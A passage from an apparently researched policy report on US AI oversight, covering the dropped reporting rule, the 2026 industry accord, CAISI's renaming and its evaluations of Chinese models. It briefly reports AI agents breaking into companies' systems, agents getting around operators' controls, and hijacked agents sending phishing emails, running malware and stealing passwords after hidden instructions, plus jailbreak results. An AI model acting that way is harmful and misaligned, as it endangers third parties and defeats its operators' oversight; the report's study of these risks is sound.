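Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, handled the job. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. Some of them answered, since its later proposal refers to companies that "completed the survey". Section 705 bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned.

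BIS published its proposal to make reporting routine on 11 September 2024. Companies would have notified it every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any qualifying cluster, they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which a company had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had none under way or planned.

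The proposal also raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, roughly two and a half full-time jobs, which is very little for firms of this size. In its announcement, BIS called the information "vital" for making sure that AI was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse.

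Commerce took comments until 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election, and never completed the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still described it as unfinished that November. As of February 2026, the official file contained only the proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal, according to FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*.

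Revoking Biden's order therefore changed less than the wording of section 4.2 suggests. Trump cancelled a standing instruction under which Commerce had carried out one known survey, and he removed the main reason to finish the quarterly reporting rule. But Commerce could still have surveyed developers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act and Obama's 2012 order, for as long as Congress kept the act in force. The act's 2019 renewal ran to September 2025.

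Trump's advisers put no reporting duty in its place, and their plan does not recommend that Commerce finish the rule or repeat the survey. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists no developer reporting among the first pillar's main initiatives.

### Did the law allow it?

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists argued that the Defense Production Act gave Biden no such power. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability was divided over whether he had abused the Act.

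Mehra (2025) sets out the objection in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. She starts with the text of the act. Congress passed it to make sure that the country has the goods it needs for national defence, which the act defines as a list of programmes that includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 lets the president demand information for "the enforcement or administration" of the act, so in her view he can demand it only for national defence as the act defines it.

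Mehra then notes that presidents have mostly used the act to obtain scarce goods, such as minerals during the Cold War or ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI isn't scarce, and Biden was asking for information rather than goods. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a sweeping new power in a law unless Congress clearly granted it.

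Part of Mehra's case rests on the wrong passages of the order. To show that the reporting duty had little to do with defence, she quotes lines about ethical development, content labels and discrimination, but these come from Biden's opening statement of purpose and principles. Section 4.2 has its own stated aim, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence, and none of the four dangers it names concerns bias or jobs.

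Commerce officials had also tried to connect the reporting requirement to defence in their proposed rule. They argued that manufacturers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the defence industry will need the most capable models to stay competitive. In their view, the government must therefore know who is building these models, whether they are reliable enough for military use, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what hostile groups could do with them. This is a reasonable case for asking about models the military might use, but a less convincing reason to question every developer above the threshold indefinitely.

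LawAI calls the public arguments against the duty "legally dubious", including the claim that the act covers production and not restriction. But it finds Biden's use of section 705 unusual, because earlier industry surveys recorded conditions at one moment, while Biden wanted continuing reports in peacetime. Compared with those earlier surveys, the single survey of January 2024 was fairly safe legally, and the quarterly rule was more open to challenge. Peacetime surveys of this type had drawn objections before. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". No court settled the matter. Nobody had sued when LawAI wrote, and the revocation left little to challenge.

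Mehra wanted Trump to keep some of the power. She thought courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries, provided it addressed specific threats and was clearly connected to defence needs. So even a critic of section 4.2 had described a narrower duty that Trump could have kept, but he chose to have none.

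The same legal argument came back in May 2026, when the Trump White House was considering a review system for powerful models. Ball, who had drafted the AI Action Plan a year earlier, and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president probably could not force companies to take part. They wrote that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into the Defense Production Act, and they recommended a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release.

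Their argument relies partly on Mehra's history of the act, so it isn't a fully independent second opinion. They were also considering a stricter requirement than Biden's. Section 705 expressly covers information, reports and records, which a company can supply without giving officials access to the model itself. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that made pre-release access voluntary.

### The promises of 2023 and 2026

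Biden had also relied on voluntary commitments. Seven companies made them at the White House in July 2023, three months before he signed his order: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. Other promises covered labels for AI-generated content and research into bias and privacy. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations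 on the same subjects took effect.

Trump signed his own agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. On the same day he ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the other signatories were executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All but xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Ten of the fifteen companies that made those commitments did not sign the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, although Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives were at the meeting with Trump.

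The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
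3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

The promise about hacking reflects recent events. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems.

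The Accord is more demanding than the 2023 commitments in one respect. In 2023, outside testers were to look for dangers in a model. The 2026 auditors must also assess whether the company's own safeguards work, and directors must follow up on the findings. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can choose its own auditor, and the signatories will agree on standards among themselves.

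The Accord is much weaker on disclosure. Section 4.2 required developers to give information to the Commerce Department, and the 2023 signatories promised to share some with governments and the public. Under the Accord's four layers, reports go no further than the company's own board. An auditor could find a serious fault, and a board committee could deal with it, without any government official learning of it.

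| | Section 4.2 (2023) | Voluntary commitments (2023) | Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | 15 companies | Six companies |
| Testing | Report the results of red-teaming | Test before release, partly with outsiders | Monitor models; have outsiders assess the controls |
| Who received the information | Commerce Department | Other companies, governments, the public | Each company's board committee |
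| Enforcement | Legal duty under the Defense Production Act | No penalties | No penalties |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the agreement's terms as "police yourselves". Breaking a promise might still have legal consequences. LawAI lists the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier models, and a company that advertised an audit that never took place could face a deception complaint. The same would apply to the 2023 promises.

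Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that regular meetings between the signatories to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a remedy. It lets a president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. Trump could therefore protect companies that cooperate on safety by using the same act that Biden used to compel reports.

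Biden obtained promises first and made some of what they covered compulsory within months, whereas Trump removed those requirements and obtained promises 20 months later. The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, but they set no date.

### State laws and federal pressure on them

While the federal duty was gone, states began to create their own. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure or audit requirements for AI developers. According to Crowell & Moring, state laws require transparency plans and critical incident reports, and Illinois also requires safety audits. In October 2026, California passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. The state laws bind companies whether or not they signed the Accord.

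The Trump administration has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. The AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funds for states with burdensome rules, and Trump went further in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, on a national framework for AI law. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, refer those that conflicted with federal policy to a litigation task force at the Justice Department, and set conditions that could cost some states federal broadband money. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the list of laws was overdue.

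The same order requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and transparency standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws. The standard would be the nearest federal equivalent to section 4.2 since the revocation, but the commission does not begin work until 90 days after Commerce identifies the state laws. In late October 2026, Congress was still considering a different option, the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring describe the bill as including many of the principles in the Accord and the state laws, among them internal risk management and independent evaluation.

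## The government's AI testing institute before and after its renaming

Developers no longer have to report their own safety tests to the federal government, but several of the largest let the testing institute at NIST examine their models. The institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and renamed again in autumn 2026. The case for continuity between Biden and Trump depends heavily on whether its job changed along with its name.

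### The institute under Biden

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of Biden signing his order. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks and known harms. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes an office that tried to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them.

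The institute needed models to test but had no power to require companies to provide them. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The agreements let it examine each company's major new models before and after release, and work with the company on ways to measure and reduce risks.

The first joint evaluation with the British government's own institute covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry. In autumn 2024 the two teams tested an upgraded version of that model in four areas before Anthropic released it:

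- **Biology:** how well it could help with laboratory research that might also be useful to a weapon-maker.
- **Cyber:** how well it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Software and AI development:** how well it could write programs and do machine-learning research, an early indication of whether AI might speed up its own development.
- **Safeguards:** how well its refusals withstood jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

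In December 2024 the institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that did not cover safeguards. Both reports covered American models, and testing of each model began before its public release.

### The mandate of June 2025

Lutnick announced the renaming on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. MeriTalk reported that Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. NIST (2025) said in slides for an advisory committee that the center would stay inside the agency and keep working with its other AI programmes.

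Lutnick gave the center six functions, which SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reprinted at the time. The current list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely matches his. The table compares the institute's work under Biden with Lutnick's six functions.

| Function | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
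|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Industry's main contact in government, under Biden's 2024 national security memorandum | Industry's "primary point of contact" |
| Agreements | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and outside evaluators |
| Testing | Before and after release | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Guidance | Measuring and reducing risks; authenticating AI-generated content | Measuring and improving security; help with voluntary industry standards |
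| Risk areas | New risks and known harms, without a fixed list | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare American and rival systems, track the use of foreign ones, look for backdoors and malign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; secure American dominance of standards |

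The first three rows changed little. The wording changed most in the risk areas. None of CAISI's six functions contains the word "safety", and none mentions the authentication of AI-generated content. The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed. CAISI's list of examples, like the plan's, leaves out the danger of a model escaping human control. But the center addressed that danger in practice in October 2026, when it and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

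Biden's officials wanted the institute to develop shared testing methods with its foreign counterparts. Lutnick asked the renamed center to represent American interests against foreign regulators, which is closer to trade negotiation than to scientific testing.

The second renaming, in 2026, changed far less than the first. On its current page, NIST uses "SI" instead of "AI", following Trump's order that agencies use the term "super intelligence", but the six functions are otherwise nearly the same.

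### What Trump's advisers added in the plan

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, Trump's advisers gave CAISI a much longer list of tasks in the AI Action Plan. It shares most of them with other agencies. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, they recommended that CAISI:

- lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks;
- help build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluation with NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department;
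- give priority to research on interpretability, on keeping AI under human control, and on making it withstand attack;
- help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects;
- help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack;
- strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents;
- help write technical standards for high-security data centres;
- recruit leading AI researchers, as other agencies would also do.

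The advisers also asked CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its findings, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Several of these tasks would have suited the AI Safety Institute. The advisers restored part of what Lutnick had left out by including research on control and interpretability, which is closer to safety researchers' concerns than any of his six functions. The tasks on foreign intelligence and Chinese models follow his mandate more closely.

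### The agreements after the renaming

CAISI kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center would evaluate the companies' models before deployment and conduct "targeted research", and the older agreements now reflected Lutnick's directions and the plan. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the tests would take place in classified environments.

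The number of companies with announced agreements rose from two under Biden to five under Trump. Neither announcement included Meta, which signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 Accord. For anyone who judges continuity by whether the government can see unreleased models, these agreements are better evidence than any statement of purpose, because each company could have refused.

It is harder to tell what changed in the older agreements. "Renegotiated" could mean that the parties updated the institute's name and its list of tasks, or that they dropped subjects such as research on reducing risks that have little to do with national security. The announcements alone aren't enough to tell which.

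CAISI's later work shows that developers kept cooperating. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI ran the American models without their "system-level safeguards", the filters around a model that block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The developers presumably arranged this access, since ordinary customers can't switch the filters off.

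The institute's partnerships with evaluators also continued. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, became a partner in February 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. In October 2026, after the office had been renamed twice, Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, a standard set of scored test tasks. The benchmark, DualChem, should help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

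### How far behind the Chinese models were

CAISI published five main evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai built the models, which are open-weight. (Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3 a few days after CAISI's assessment.)

| Model | Published | What CAISI tested | Result on capability | Party talking points tested? |
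|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, against four American models | Behind on almost every benchmark | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship in four languages | The best Chinese model at release, still behind | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, and cost | About eight months behind | No |
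| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, security and safeguards | Similar to an American model from six months earlier | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capabilities only | Well below the best American models, above GLM-5.2 | No |

In the first evaluation, NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released five weeks later, did better, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. CAISI's scores are slightly more favorable to Kimi than that summary. The two models tied at 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi scored 50.5 and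 V3.1 scored 36.7. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems.

In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) introduced a way to express the whole gap as a number of months. It adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has one ability score θᵢ, and each task *j* has one difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

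pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI used software to estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 means the American model's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it would be expected to solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

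A single ability score hides how much the gap between two models varies from test to test. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A set of tests with more mathematics would have shown a smaller gap. To address this, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and gave each of the five fields equal weight.

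PortBench also helps explain why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months older. CAISI had built PortBench and kept it private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions, even by accident. But this also means outsiders can't check the questions.

By the summer the gap was smaller. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Britain's institute, UK AISI, independently reached a compatible result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

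CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. One used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target machine, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

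The other experiment was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders, that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and that the designers had built in a way to complete the attack.

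### Security, refusals and cost

Besides capability, CAISI tested whether outsiders could use the Chinese models to do harm. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious questions when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

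GLM-5.2 did much better on the same kind of attack. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded, although it resisted less well than closed American models when CAISI's software kept devising new attacks. It refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

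CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals altogether. These results therefore measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, and a determined attacker would face less resistance.

CAISI's findings on cost reversed as the models changed. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

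Lutnick used the 2025 evaluation for a political message, declaring in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The web reports on Kimi K2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 include no statement from a politician, and the V4 report includes a finding about cost that staff would probably have left out if they were reporting only what suited the secretary.

### Testing for Communist Party talking points

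The AI Safety Institute did not test models for political messages, but CAISI did in its first two evaluations of Chinese models, as Trump's advisers had recommended. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

In its evaluation of Kimi K2, CAISI asked the model a set of questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with on average. The share was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

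The difference between languages is the most useful of these findings because the model, questions and graders were the same for each language. Even if CAISI's list of talking points is biased, the bias should affect each language about equally. An American firm using the model in English would encounter much less censorship than a user in China.

Comparisons between models or over time are weaker because CAISI had added questions and flagged more narratives since the DeepSeek evaluation. It warned that scores from the two evaluations were not directly comparable.

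The talking-points score was the most political addition to CAISI's work. CAISI had reported results for it twice before, but did not include it in any of the three evaluations it published in 2026. The institute may have had practical reasons, since the Kimi K3 assessment covered only cyber capabilities and the others concentrated on performance and misuse.

### Who appears in the public reports

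In late 2024, government testers published their findings on two American models. After the renaming, CAISI's main published evaluations covered Chinese models already on the market and included American models only for comparison.

CAISI was still testing American models in private, and its agreements with developers provide for more such tests. But outsiders could see less of this work than before.

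Events partly explain why the institute compared Chinese models with American ones. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had since risen by nearly 1,000%. Biden's officials had never faced a Chinese model that American companies were adopting so fast. Britain's institute also compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones in 2026, without instruction from Trump, so the American institute might well have done the same under a Democratic president.

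The voluntary agreements probably matter too. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, run it on its own servers and publish the results. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's consent, and a developer that disliked the published results could refuse next time. The old institute faced the same problem but still published two reports in its last two months under Biden. Two reports are too few to show that Trump's officials ended an established practice.

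The Wilson Center counted the 2026 evaluations as evidence of "an operating evaluation function" but found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. By August 2026 the government's testing center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

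### The network of testing institutes

Biden's officials had tried to make testing an international effort. In November 2024 they hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The United States stayed in the network after the change of president. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping "safety" from the title. Britain's Labour government had dropped the word in February 2025, four months before Lutnick did, when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. Dropping the word is therefore not by itself a sign of Trump's politics.

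The American and British institutes have continued to work together. They jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026, and CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that the British institute wrote. It is less clear how much CAISI now does with the network's other members. Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation gives the center a reason to be wary of any network that might help other governments write rules, though shared methods of measurement need not lead to rules.

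### Was it only a new name?

When Lutnick announced the change, MacKenzie described it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the government to test AI and so had reason to protect the institute by calling its work uncontroversial. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued the opposite, that policy had turned from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to putting innovation, speed and competition first.

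Neither had much evidence yet, because CAISI had published no evaluation. MacKenzie's view of the core mission has held up fairly well since. The center has kept its British partner and more than doubled the number of companies it works with. It still tests whether unreleased models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and if that testing is the "core mission", Trump's officials expanded it.

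Carvao's prediction about priorities was too sweeping, because a government that put speed above everything would have had little reason to seek more agreements to examine models before release. He was more accurate about public accountability. The AI Safety Institute published some of its findings on American products, while CAISI mostly published findings on Chinese ones. A company deciding whether to download GLM-5.2 could read 21 pages from government testers on the model's weaknesses, but it could find no comparable CAISI report on the American models it was more likely to buy.

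## National-security testing and the June 2026 order

Some tests of AI models require classified information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, testers have to know which weapon details are classified and whether the model has them right. NIST's institute does mostly unclassified work, so Biden gave much of the classified testing to other agencies. Trump replaced Biden's arrangements in June 2026, in two documents he signed three days apart.

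### Who tested what under Biden

On 24 October 2024, Biden divided the testing work in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The Biden order had called for such a memorandum a year earlier. Developers could refuse any of the tests.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
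| Cyberattacks | The institute at NIST | National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic spying and code-breaking agency |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, through the agency that maintains the country's warheads |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The institute | Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute, which were to plan the tests together |
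| Models acting without human direction | The institute | None assigned |

Biden gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two models before their release. The tests were to assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, do harm on their own, or build other models capable of the same things. Where appropriate, the institute's tests were also to cover civil rights risks such as discrimination.

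The institute also coordinated the other agencies. Any agency that tested an AI system had to send the institute the results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer. The institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year.

The Energy Department had to finish a first check for nuclear risk within 30 days of receiving a model. It would test the model as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, again after extra training meant to bring out its abilities. Classified testing for chemical and biological risk was at an earlier stage, and the agencies had 210 days to write a plan for it. The plan had to include safeguards to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons research.

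Most of these deadlines fell after Biden had left office, and the instructions were still in force when Trump's officials took over. The NSA had until 21 February 2025 to be able to run its cyber tests, and the institute's first annual report was due on 21 July 2025, two days before the White House published the plan.

Biden's officials set up one joint body before he left office, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute announced on 20 November 2024. The Department of Energy (2024) said it brought together experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. MeriTalk reported that the taskforce's fields included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. NIST (2024) presented it as the way to carry out the approach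 Biden had ordered in NSM-25.

SIIA, a software industry association, noted that the institute would chair the taskforce. This would put a civilian office barely a year old in charge of a group that included the country's largest intelligence agency. In June 2026 Trump made a different choice about who should lead, and neither of his two documents mentions the taskforce.

### What happened to NSM-25

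NSM-25 stayed in place for more than 16 months after Trump revoked the Biden order. His 45-day review of Biden's security memoranda was due to end in March 2025, but he did not replace NSM-25 until 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance.

The reasons given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) were that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The "ideological mandates" are presumably Biden's repeated instructions to protect human rights, civil rights and privacy. The complaint about suppliers fits the text poorly, because Biden had told officials to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete and the government would have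 a wide range of systems to choose from.

Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Trump requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that he tells them little about how to do it.

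Trump's NSPM-11 retained testing but changed its aim. Biden had wanted agencies to find out what an attacker could do with a commercial model. Trump mainly wanted to know whether the systems that soldiers and intelligence officers use are secure and reliable, and whether their users can control them. He gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems, and called for a test range for national-security uses if Congress funded it.

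One part of NSPM-11 is closer to Biden's approach. Trump told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies, which might include joint red-teaming. They were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center, the same office to which Biden had assigned classified cyber tests. But the partnerships are mainly meant to protect American AI technology from attack and theft.

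NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department. When Trump cancelled NSM-25, the institute lost the presidential instruction that had made it the main contact for developers and the coordinator for other agencies. It still had the similar role that Lutnick gave it in June 2025, but a commerce secretary cannot order the NSA or the Energy Department to share test results with NIST.

The Energy Department is also no longer directed to test commercial models for nuclear risk, and the agencies are no longer directed to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risk. Trump may have assigned some of this work elsewhere, since NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex within 90 days.

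### What the plan had recommended

In July 2025, while NSM-25 was still in force, Trump's advisers had endorsed much of the same work. They wrote in the plan that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and that dangers in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what US adversaries would soon have.

The advisers recommended that the institute lead evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers", along with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyber risks, which is close to the division of labour in NSM-25. An official who had followed NSM-25 could have followed the plan without changing course, except that the advisers left out Biden's deadlines and the risk of models that act without human direction.

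### Why Trump signed a new order

Officials became more worried about cyberattacks in the spring of 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Anthropic's Mythos "shocked the cybersecurity world", and that experts said it could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to key partners so they could secure the most critical software.

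A model of this type helps both defenders and attackers, because both need to find flaws in programs. Defenders benefit if they get the model early enough to fix their systems before attackers have something similar. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for this reason, and Trump's officials built their order around the same idea.

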